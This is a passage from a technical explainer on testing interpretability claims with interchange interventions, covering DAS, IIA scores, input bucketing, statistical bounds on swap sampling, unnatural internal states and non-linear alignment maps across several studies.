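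The combined model fits better but needs 44 fitted numbers for a list of 20 (one positional weight, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights and three numbers for the width). It also tracks the group number, the word in the question and the answer word, while the positional account tracked only the group number. The data for fitting and testing come from the same task and the same list length, with every combination of positions equally common. Separate fits for a sports task and for a Qwen model reached similar scores, between 0.92 and 0.95.

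### Models that handle word order differently

All nine of these models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a technique that makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of three-way swap with 20 groups on 22 models. Thirteen of the 22 apply RoPE the same way in every layer, and the other nine are hybrids that change or drop it in some layers. The tests covered 29 binding tasks, with 1,000 samples per task.

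Among the swaps that matched one of the three accounts, the positional account had the largest share in every standard RoPE model, while the lexical or reflexive account had the largest share in every hybrid. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in a small Gemma 4 model. It differed only slightly between the lowest standard model, at about 37%, and the highest hybrid, at about 35%. These two shares are converted from the ratios of positional to other answers that Enouen and Galhotra report, which were 0.59 and 0.53.

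To test whether RoPE itself causes the difference, they also compared small models that another group had trained with the same settings except for attention and word order. In one design, every second layer attends only to a short stretch of nearby text. Removing RoPE from the other layers, which attend to the whole text, cut the ratio from 0.40 to 0.14. The short-range layers alone didn't lower it, since a plain model with RoPE and full attention in every layer had a ratio of 0.30. This test used only a task about objects in boxes, where even the standard small model relied mostly on the lexical variable. So the positional share depends on the task as well as the model, and a figure pooled over 29 tasks depends on which tasks were included.

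### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the U-shape because they plotted success against position, which they already had reason to suspect. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, by Puyin, Tan and colleagues, describes a way to look for such boundaries without knowing beforehand what to plot. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
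2. Find an alignment for the variable with any standard method, such as DAS.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and join two points if both swaps give the answer that the high-level model predicts. Then look for large sets of inputs in which almost every pair is joined. These sets are the "buckets", and whatever remains goes into a last bucket.
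4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully joined set in a graph is computationally hard, so the third step uses an approximation. The program starts from each of the ten inputs with the most connections and repeatedly adds the input that leaves the set most densely joined, as long as at least 98% of the set's pairs are joined. It keeps the largest set it finds, removes it from the graph and repeats the search.

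In a test with a known answer, Puyin and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, an old 12-layer language model, to judge a logical formula about six tokens, t₀ to t₅. The formula has three basic parts and two combinations:

- o₁ is true if t₂ ≠ t₄, o₂ is true if t₀ ≠ t₅, and o₃ is true if t₁ = t₃.
- o₄ is "o₁ and o₂".
- o₅, the answer, is "o₄ or o₃".

Each of the three basic parts is true half the time, and the trained network was right on 99.7% of test inputs. The first high-level model contained only the answer, o₅. DAS found a site for o₅ partway through the network with an IIA of about 0.78, which is well above chance but well short of a faithful description. The graph then split the inputs into two buckets, one where o₄ is always false and one where it is always true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each bucket but often failed between them.

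### The logic task by hand

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the site carries only o₃, but the researcher has labelled it o₅. A swap then brings in the source's o₃ and leaves the base's o₄ alone, so the network computes

base's o₄ or source's o₃.

The high-level model expects the swap to bring in the source's whole answer, which is

source's o₄ or source's o₃.

If the source's o₃ is true, both expressions are true and the swap succeeds. If it is false, they agree only when the base and the source have the same o₄. So swaps always succeed within a bucket and succeed half the time between buckets. Since o₄ is true for a quarter of the inputs, the cases are:

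| Base's o₄ | Source's o₄ | Share of pairs | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | 100% |
| true | true | 1/16 | 100% |
| false | true | 3/16 | 50% |
| true | false | 3/16 | 50% |

The calculated total for an idealized site is 10/16 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 13/16, or about 81%, which is close to the measured 78%. A site that carried nothing would score about 53%, because the base and source have the same answer that often. The real site probably carries mostly o₃. The 78% score alone can't establish this, since other mixtures of information could produce it. The two buckets are better evidence, because they split along o₄ as the calculation predicts.

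The same site would score differently on other inputs. If o₄ is true with probability p and everything else stays the same, IIA is 1 − p(1 − p). IIA is 100% if o₄ is always false, 81% if it is true a quarter of the time, and 75% if it is true half the time. Someone who tested only inputs with o₄ false would conclude that the site carries the whole answer.

The graph's condition is stricter than IIA because it requires swaps to succeed in both directions. The graph joins two inputs from different buckets only if o₃ is true in both, which happens a quarter of the time. In the idealized case, 81% of swaps succeed, but only about 72% of pairs would be joined. The largest fully joined set would be exactly the inputs with o₄ false.

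The bucket with o₄ true scores 100% because every answer in it is true. No swap within it can change the predicted answer, so a site that carried no information would also score 100%. The failures between buckets show that the label was wrong.

Puyin and colleagues then added o₄ to the high-level model and repeated the procedure. DAS found o₄ almost perfectly at one site and partially at an earlier one, where the buckets split along o₁. After these two rounds they had recovered the whole formula, including the order of its steps, which distinguishes it from "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", a formula that always gives the same answer by different steps. But they knew the formula in advance. In a language model with unknown variables, someone would have to look at the buckets and guess how they differ.

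### Binding again, with ten groups

For the second setting, Puyin and colleagues tested the positional account in the small Gemma 2 model, on lists of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. They paired up 512 of the correctly answered prompts, giving 130,816 pairs, and swapped each pair in both directions.

Only 24% of the pairs were joined, meaning that both swaps succeeded. At most one swap succeeded in each of the other pairs, so IIA is between 24% and 62%. With the groups numbered from 0 to 9, the well-described bucket consisted mostly of questions about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the other bucket mostly of questions about groups 3 to 8. The search recovered the U-shape without any information about which position in the list each question was about.

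They trained two classifiers to sort new prompts. One used only the group number and learned the rule just described. Among the prompts it placed in the good bucket, 90% of swaps succeeded and 81% of pairs were joined. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its good bucket, the figures were 98% and 97%.

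The second classifier's higher score suggests that the group number doesn't fully determine where the positional variable works. But a classifier can also score higher by admitting fewer inputs, so we need to know how many it admitted. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as a trade-off and measures a hypothesis's strength, at a given level of fidelity, by how many inputs it explains with some internal structure. A high-level model with no intermediate variables is trivially faithful because it makes no claim about the network's internals. In experiments with GPT-2-small on arithmetic and logic, switching between high-level models depending on the input gave stronger hypotheses at every level of fidelity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues followed this approach when they combined their three accounts.

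### The languages of cities

The third setting tests factual knowledge. RAVEL is a benchmark that checks whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the language of a city, from others such as its country, continent or time zone. Puyin and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B and prompts like "People in Paris speak…". They used a version of DAS that trains swaps to bring in the source city's language without changing answers about other attributes.

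On held-out pairs, the language variable had an IIA of only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined in the graph. The graph contained one dense bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities were loosely connected and had a very low IIA.

The 98% on pairs of English-speaking cities shows that the swap does no damage there, but it does not establish that the variable works for English and Spanish. Both cities in each pair have the same language, so these are inert pairs, for which the high-level model predicts no change. A part of the residual stream that carried nothing about language would also score close to 100% on them. Swaps from an English-speaking city to a Spanish-speaking one do test whether the site carries language, and they mostly fail. Puyin and colleagues likewise conclude that the method isolated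 language only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

### Choosing the inputs after the fact

It makes sense to drop the inputs a network answers wrongly, because a failed swap on them may reveal nothing about the variable. Accuracy is above 98% on the logic and binding tasks, so the filter removes few of their inputs. It would remove many more on harder tasks. If a network answers 70% of inputs correctly and both the base and the source have to pass, only 49% of pairs remain.

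The removed inputs may also be the ones where the variable works worst. Language models tend to miss facts in the middle of long texts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a noisy positional signal and a weakening lexical signal might explain this. If they are right, the filter would remove many of the inputs where the positional signal is noisiest, and the score would rise. A high-level model of the network should also account for its mistakes, as the finer variable did in the two-scale network.

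Puyin and colleagues also choose the buckets after seeing which swaps fail. The search only accepts sets with at least 98% of pairs joined, so a high score inside a bucket is guaranteed and isn't a separate finding. The useful evidence is the bucket's size and whether it predicts anything new. If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs were joined at random, the largest fully joined set would have about eight inputs. A much larger bucket reflects some real structure, but a bucket of five or six could arise by chance, and the program accepts sets as small as two.

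The classifiers guard against this by sorting inputs that played no part in the search. But these inputs have the same template and list length as those in the search, so they test whether the boundary is stable for lists of ten. The rule "groups 0, 1, 2 and 9" can't hold for every list length, because group 9 is the last group in a list of ten but is in the middle of a list of 20, where the positional account explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

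## How much does the score depend on the strength of the swaps and on sampling error?

Researchers choose which inputs a swap uses and how much of the internal state it replaces. The same high-level model can pass when swaps replace a few units and fail when they replace half a layer. Most tests also use a random sample of swaps from a much larger set, so part of the difference between two scores may be sampling error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses both problems.

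The quantity to estimate in this framework is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over declared distributions of inputs and interventions. IIA is one such average. The strength of the swaps is part of the intervention distribution, so using stronger swaps tests a different claim.

### One compressed network at two strengths

Asiaee trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. It classifies more than 98% of test images correctly. The high-level model here is a smaller network rather than a short algorithm. It keeps only some of the units in the second hidden layer, and each retained unit counts as a variable. Variance-based pruning drops the units whose activity varies least across training images, and random pruning drops units at random. Affine compression also drops units but compensates with weighted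 sums of the retained ones.

Each trial draws a base image and a source image. Each retained unit takes its value from the source run with probability p. The trial makes the same replacements in the full network and the smaller one, then checks whether both give the same digit.

| Method | Units retained | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| affine compression | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
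| affine compression | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| affine compression | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| variance-based pruning | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| variance-based pruning | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| variance-based pruning | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| random pruning | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With 256 retained units, the swaps replace about 26 units at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5. Any combination of replaced units is possible at either setting, but the probabilities of those combinations differ so much that the limits on how far the score can change between settings allow almost any change.

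A fourth method, hard pruning, scored about 0.10, no better than guessing among ten digits. It scored this low even with 384 units retained, where random pruning scored 0.988. The paper doesn't explain this, so the setup may have been faulty.

### Why half-and-half swaps are harder

Only a weighted sum separates the second hidden layer from the output, so we can work out what p does. Each unit adds a fixed multiple of its activity to the score of each digit, and the digit with the highest score wins. Suppose the retained units put "3" ahead of "8" by 10 points on the base image, and "8" ahead of "3" by 10 points on the source image. After a swap, the average lead of "3" is

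(1 − p) × 10 − p × 10 = 10 × (1 − 2p),

which is 8 points at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0.5.

The swap doesn't change the dropped units, so in the full network they still add what they added on the base image, for example 1 point for "3". The pruned network lacks this point, which makes no difference when the lead is 8 but often decides the answer when the lead is close to 0. The missing contribution is the same at every p. Stronger swaps make the two networks disagree more often because they bring both close to a tie, where a small omission changes the answer, and not because the pruned network becomes a worse copy of the original.

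In affine compression, the smaller network reconstructs the dropped units from the retained ones, and at p = 0.5 half of the retained units hold values from the source image. This may be why the score for affine compression falls further than the score for variance-based pruning.

At p = 0.5 the result also depends on how the test measures disagreement. IIA measures only whether the two networks give the same digit, while KL divergence compares the probabilities they assign to all ten digits. In a separate sensitivity test, Asiaee found fidelities between 0.94 and 0.99 for p up to 0.2, with no detectable difference between the measures. At p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 by matching digits and 0.578 by KL divergence, capped at 1. The two measures average different quantities, so they need not agree. They give similar results under weak swaps because both errors are close to zero.

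### How many swaps are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error for independent draws of any quantity between 0 and 1. With n swaps,

probability that the error exceeds ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, we set the right side to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²) = 3.689 / (2ε²).

An interval that extends 2 points either side of the measured score (a half-width of 0.02) requires 3.689/0.0008 swaps, which rounds up to 4,612. A half-width of 5 points requires 738 swaps, and a half-width of 1 point requires 18,445. The number of swaps required doesn't depend on the size of the network.

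This formula gives a margin of error of 15 points either way for the 80 samples in Prakash and colleagues' test of the positional account, and about 1 point for the 19,200 test examples that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used for DAS.

The usual form of Hoeffding's bound requires independent swaps, but the 261,632 swaps in Puyin, Tan and colleagues' binding test all come from 512 prompts, so each prompt takes part in 1,022 of them. The version of the bound for averages over all pairs uses 256, the number of pairs that can be formed without reusing a prompt. The confidence interval then has a half-width of 8.5 points, compared with 0.3 if the swaps are treated as independent.

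Choosing the best of many results also reduces precision. To correct for this, someone who tests 100 places in a network and reports the highest score can divide the 5% error probability by 100. Each place then needs 10,368 swaps instead of 4,612 for a half-width of 2 points.

### Checking the score while the test runs

Hoeffding's guarantee applies when the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. In practice, people check the score after, say, 100, 500 and 1,000 swaps and stop when they like the result. Each check has up to a 5% chance of giving an interval that misses the true value, and stopping at a favourable score makes it more likely that the reported interval is one of the misses. After ten checks, the formula guarantees only that the chance of at least one miss is at most 50%.

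A confidence sequence solves this with one interval for every sample size, built so that all of them contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The simplest version divides the 5% among all sample sizes and gives the nth interval a share of

5% × 6/(π²n²).

The shares add up to exactly 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The researcher can then check the score as often as they want, but the intervals are wider. After 5,000 swaps the half-width is 4.6 points instead of 1.9, and it takes about 31,100 swaps to bring it down to 2 points.

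Asiaee also uses a version based on betting, which needs fewer swaps because a score near 100% varies little. To test whether the failure rate could be 10%, we imagine a gambler who starts with 1 coin and bets before each swap that it will succeed. If the failure rate is 10%, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 coins, we can therefore reject a failure rate of 10%. With the largest bet the method allows, each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough to reach 20 coins.

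For variance-based pruning with 256 units at p = 0.1, 64 swaps were enough to establish a fidelity of at least 0.90, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141. Asiaee also simulated 500 runs, checking the results after every 10 swaps, and the 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies the same kind of statistics to sparse autoencoder features.

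### Looking for failures without changing the target

After finding failures, a researcher will want to draw more swaps like them. The plain average then no longer estimates the declared target, but importance weights correct for this.

The two-scale example again has only small-scale bases, and its declared distribution draws a large-scale source 10% of the time. A quarter of the cross-scale swaps fail, so the true failure rate is 2.5%. If the researcher instead draws half of the sources from the declared distribution and half from large-scale inputs only, large-scale sources make up 55% of the sample and the unweighted failure rate rises to 13.75%.

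Each swap gets a weight, which is its probability under the declared rule divided by its probability in the actual draw. This is 0.10/0.55 = 2/11 for a large-scale source and 0.90/0.45 = 2 for a small-scale one. The weighted failure rate is

55% × 25% × 2/11 = 2.5%,

which is the declared target again. Drawing half of the sources by the declared rule keeps every weight at 2 or below, so no single swap can dominate the average. The researcher can change the rest of the drawing rule after every swap, as long as they settle it before seeing the next result.

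A swap that the declared distribution can't produce has zero weight in the score. If the distribution contained only small-scale sources, the score would stay at 100% no matter how many cross-scale failures a search found.

In Asiaee's experiments, a search that learned from earlier failures needed more swaps than plain random sampling. Showing that a poor abstraction scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 swaps with random sampling and 118 with the search, over five runs each. Showing that a good one scored above 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800. Nearly half of all swaps failed in the first test, so random sampling found failures easily. A variable that fails only on a rare kind of input would test the search better.

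### From estimating a score to choosing a test

Asiaee published this work at a peer-reviewed conference in August 2026, but it has a single author and covers only small models. Besides the digit network, Asiaee tested GPT-2-small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Asiaee restored between 3 and 13 attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from a normal run and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. About 96% to 97% returned, and 102 to 118 samples were enough to establish that at least 90% did.

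The method reliably estimates a chosen score under a chosen distribution, but it can't show that either choice was right, as Asiaee acknowledges. Testing more swaps would narrow the interval around 0.559 without showing whether p = 0.5 is a sensible test.

In larger models, too, results depend on the sample and on the strength of the intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied methods that search for a circuit, the small set of connections a model relies on for a task, and repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of the circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. In GPT-2-small, the circuit also changed when they varied the amount of noise they added to the input to create the comparison run.

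### Is the variable wrong, or the swap unnatural?

A low score under strong swaps can mean that the high-level model leaves out something the network uses. It can also mean that the swaps create internal states that no input produces, in which case the failures reveal little about how the network normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that states outside a network's natural range are hard to avoid when swapping values. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r around zero. If we take the first unit's value from a source at (r, 0) and the second from a base at (0, r), the combined state is (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that some swap of this kind leaves the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the units.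 In practice, three common methods, including a version of DAS, also produced states outside the natural distribution.

In the digit network at p = 0.5, about half of the retained units take their values from one image and half from another. Usually no single image produces that combination. The pruned network omits a contribution that the full network uses, but this omission mostly matters in near ties, which real images rarely cause.

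In a deeper network, an unnatural state can also switch on parts that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). The network has two classes, with these natural states:

| Class | State | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The unit is 0 on all four. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum is then 0.5, so the unit switches on and the network outputs "A", as the researcher intended. But the two units that produce this answer on real A inputs are still 0. Unnatural states can therefore cause misleading successes as well as misleading failures.

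### How often do unnatural states matter?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent routes like this one in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These routes do nothing on any test prompt, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them.

Liu and Chen found that an altered state's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether a swap succeeded through a planted route. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they compared successes through a planted route with genuine successes. By two distance measures, the planted-route state was the more distant one in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, which is less often than chance. The distance used by *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score text, did better than chance in some models and worse in others. *reward-lens* flags states more than two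 standard deviations away and classes them as harmful if they also have a sizeable effect on the output, but a swap that works as intended should have a sizeable effect too.

Their own check forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions relied on neurons outside this range. Learned alignments are more exposed to the problem, because training rewards any route to the expected answer. When the planted routes pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied on those routes.

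The 0.8% is evidence that standard swaps seldom succeed by accident, which makes it harder to dismiss the failures of standard swaps as accidents. But Liu and Chen examined only successes. Their check also caught at most 2.6% of the planted-route successes in which each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Swapping half of a layer's units creates unnatural combinations, so the check could miss the kind of unnaturalness that matters most at p = 0.5.

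### When one part's effect depends on the others

Even without a silent route, a component's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2-small. Copying one attention head's normal state into a run on a scrambled prompt raised the correct name's lead by 2.6, but copying the head's scrambled state into a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.3. The difference between these effects is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

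They prove that the interaction is zero if the later computation is a weighted sum, and that its largest possible size grows with the distance between the two runs' internal states. The choice of source prompt therefore also affects how strong a swap is. Ranking the heads by either effect gave nearly the same order (correlation 0.92) when the scrambled prompt only exchanged the two names, but the correlation fell to 0.51 when no name appeared twice in the scrambled prompt.

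Replacing more parts at once adds more interactions between them. For example, replacing the states of all 144 heads lowered the correct name's lead by 3.7, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.8. A high-level model whose variables act independently would fail such a test even if it described each part correctly on its own.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A failure on a half-and-half mixture is only weak evidence against the claim that a pruned network can replace the digit network on real images. But the mixtures are a fair test of the claim that each retained unit plays the same role whatever values the other units hold, and the score of 0.689 is evidence against that claim.

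## Can a learned alignment fit only the inputs it was trained on?

In the networks with hand-written weights, we could see which units carried a variable, so we only had to choose the test. In a trained network, researchers usually have to learn the alignment from example swaps, with a method such as DAS. The score then depends on both the training pairs, which determine which part of the internal state counts as the variable, and the test pairs used to score that part.

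An alignment map φ is an invertible function, such as the rotation in DAS, that rewrites a layer's internal state as a new list of numbers, some of which belong to the variable. A swap replaces those numbers with the source's and converts the result back. In effect, DAS looks for

φ* = the map with the highest IIA under the training distribution,

and the researcher reports the IIA of φ* under a test distribution. If two maps do equally well on the training pairs, nothing in the training favours the one that also works elsewhere.

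DAS can choose from many maps. These maps are rotations, and a swap depends only on which subspace the rotation assigns to the variable. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional state takes k × (d − k) free parameters. If d is 4,096, that is 4,095 parameters for a single direction and 399,600 for a 100-dimensional subspace.

The correction for reporting the best of 100 places in a network also applies to a learned map. Even if each of the map's 399,600 numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^399,600 candidate maps. Guaranteeing that the winner's training score is within 2 points of its true score would then take about 346 million training swaps, instead of the 4,612 needed for a single map fixed in advance. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer swaps may be enough in practice. Fresh test pairs avoid the problem because the researcher fixes the map before drawing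 them, but they only measure how well the map does on the distribution they come from.

### Learning an alignment in Alpaca

With the original DAS, the experimenter had to guess the size of the subspace and repeat the search for each guess. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced boundless DAS, which learns the size as well. Each variable gets a block of the rotated coordinates with movable ends b₁ and b₂, and the share of coordinate k that comes from the source is

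sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β).

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Well inside the block, both factors are close to 1, so the coordinate comes from the source. Well outside it, one factor is close to 0, so the coordinate keeps its base value. β shrinks during training, which sharpens the ends of the block. For the test, every share is set to exactly 0 or 1.

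Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave an amount. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. The rotation matrix alone had 16.8 million entries. They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

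| Variable in the high-level model | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| whether the amount is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| the same, plus whether it is below the upper bound | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| the midpoint of the two bounds | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| the two bounds as a single unit | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

All four models had the same freedom to fit, so overfitting alone can't explain why the first two did better. But training the alignment also raised the scores of the two rejected models about halfway from their baseline to Alpaca's own accuracy. A learned score well above the baseline is therefore weak evidence until we compare it with the scores of rival models.

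The prompts covered a narrow range. Amounts ran from 0.00 to 9.99, and the bounds were always 2.50 to 7.50 apart, because Alpaca made errors outside that range. Wu and colleagues report that the alignment was robust to changes in inputs and instructions, and that Alpaca used the same algorithm across a wide range of contexts. This is evidence that the rotation doesn't fit only the training prompts, but all the variations were on one task in one model.

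### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

The definition of an alignment doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function on a layer's state. They proved that a map with perfect agreement on every swap exists for any algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

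1. We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs leave different internal states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

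The proof builds φ as a lookup table. Because no two inputs produce the same state, φ can map each input's state to a unique number, repeated in every coordinate. With three coordinates, input 3 becomes (3, 3, 3) and input 7 becomes (7, 7, 7). If the first coordinate is assigned to the variable, copying that coordinate from source input 7 into base input 3 gives (7, 3, 3).

No input produces (7, 3, 3), so we can choose any state for φ to convert it back into. The three numbers identify the source and the base, which determine the algorithm's answer for this swap. By the third assumption, some internal state makes the rest of the network give that answer, so we make φ convert (7, 3, 3) into that state. Doing this for every combination makes all swaps succeed. With 16 inputs and one variable, the table needs 240 of these entries.

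The lookup table contains the algorithm's answers, so its perfect score is no evidence of how the network computes. The fifth assumption covers the remaining case, where base and source are the same input. The state (3, 3, 3) has to convert back to the network's real state for input 3, so the network has to answer correctly on its own.

The second assumption matters too. In the hand-built same/different network, first pairs of (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden state, so no map can find a variable there for the first object's identity. Swaps from these two sources always give the same output, even when the high-level model predicts different outputs.

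### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists. To see whether training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared the identity map (which swaps whole units), the rotation-like linear maps of DAS, and non-linear maps built from a small invertible neural network.

Sutter and colleagues first trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on the same/different task, where it was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the scores for the "first pair same" and "second pair same" variables fell substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, they were close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The model whose only variable is the identity of the first object stayed near 50% under every kind of map. They suspect that their maps were too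 small for it, since the hidden states seem to carry that information.

The second task was the "Mary and John" task, tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level variable records which of the two names is repeated. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet a non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions, so IIA did not track whether a model could do the task.

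This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. It can happen because a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, almost surely gives different inputs different states when its weights are random, as Sutter and colleagues proved. The map can then compute the right answer from the two states and output a state that makes the untrained layers above produce that answer.

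Pairs whose base and source are the same input expose such a map. On these pairs, IIA equals ordinary accuracy whatever φ is, so an untrained network will fail. Including them in a test, or reporting ordinary accuracy next to IIA as Sutter and colleagues did, distinguishes an untrained network from a competent one. A network that solves the task by a different algorithm would still pass.

### What linear maps rule out

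The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. After a linear swap,

new state = base state − base's part in the subspace + source's part in the subspace.

The swap writes values that depend only on the source and keeps values that depend only on the base, so a linear map can't store a separate answer for each source-base pair.

A non-linear map can change the values it writes depending on the base input, which is enough to hide a real failure. In the two-scale network, the two-valued B₁ scores 87.5% on all 1,024 pairs, because some swaps combine a first-pair gap of 1000 with a second-pair gap of 1. Let q be the second-pair gap, h₃ + h₄. Let φ change only h₁ and h₂, dividing them by q if q is above 0 and raising them to the power 0.01 if q is 0. We can always undo φ, because it leaves h₃ and h₄ unchanged and we can compute q from them.

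A source with gaps of 1000 and 0 now supplies 1000^0.01, or about 1.07. In a base with q = 1, this converts back to a first-pair gap of 1.07, and the network outputs "same relation", as the high-level model predicts. In a base with q = 1000, it converts back to about 1072, which also gives the predicted output. B₁ now scores 100% on all 1,024 pairs because the map rescales the gap. The network hasn't changed, and the size of the gap still reaches its last layer.

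This map would also pass a test on a new scale, such as gaps of 30, so testing on more inputs wouldn't necessarily expose it, but requiring the map to be linear does. This requirement also helped in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, who followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map came close to perfect only at the end, and roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

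Restricting the alignment to linear maps assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, and they may not. Sutter and colleagues point to studies in which language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These examples weaken the case for linear maps less than they seem to, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, which DAS can find. The third layer of the same/different network is a harder case. It may still carry the two "same" variables in a form that a linear map misses, or the non-linear map may have recomputed them from the remaining information, and the scores don't distinguish between these possibilities. Sutter and colleagues say that their results inclined them to favour linear maps, but that they can't formally justify this.

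Linear maps can also fit the wrong thing. DAS, which is linear, still came to rely on the silent routes that Liu and Chen planted. The language variable for cities, also learned with linear maps, scored 14.3% on held-out pairs. In Alpaca, IIA occasionally exceeded the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues saw the same with linear maps and take it as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task.

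### New examples and new kinds of input

Sutter and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find the perfect map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on unseen inputs. Their non-linear maps worked on held-out test sentences. But when the training and test sets used different names, IIA on the test set was low, as we would expect if the maps had memorized what to do with each name.

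A held-out test set can contain new sentences with the same names, which test whether the map has memorized particular sentences, or new names, which test whether it has found something the network uses for names in general. Testing on new names is the stronger check, and for most purposes it is also stronger than requiring the map to be linear. Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and it may be too strict or too loose, while a test on new names can show that a particular alignment fails.

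Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on linear alignments in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether a variable learned on ordinary prompts could predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, would answer unusual prompts correctly.

The study used five tasks: the name task, the price task, finding a city's country, multiple-choice exam questions, and a request to pretend not to know Harry Potter. For each task, it ran DAS on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. It then made two kinds of change to parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect the solution, such as replacing US names with those of ancient Chinese poets or adding typos to the price question.

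Counterfactual simulation predicts whether a model's answer is correct by copying a variable between runs. Suppose the model answers "Peru" to an unusual prompt about a city. The method copies the country variable from that run into runs on several ordinary prompts. If those runs now also output "Peru", the variable carried the answer, and the method predicts that "Peru" is correct. If they don't, the model probably reached its answer some other way, and the method predicts a mistake.

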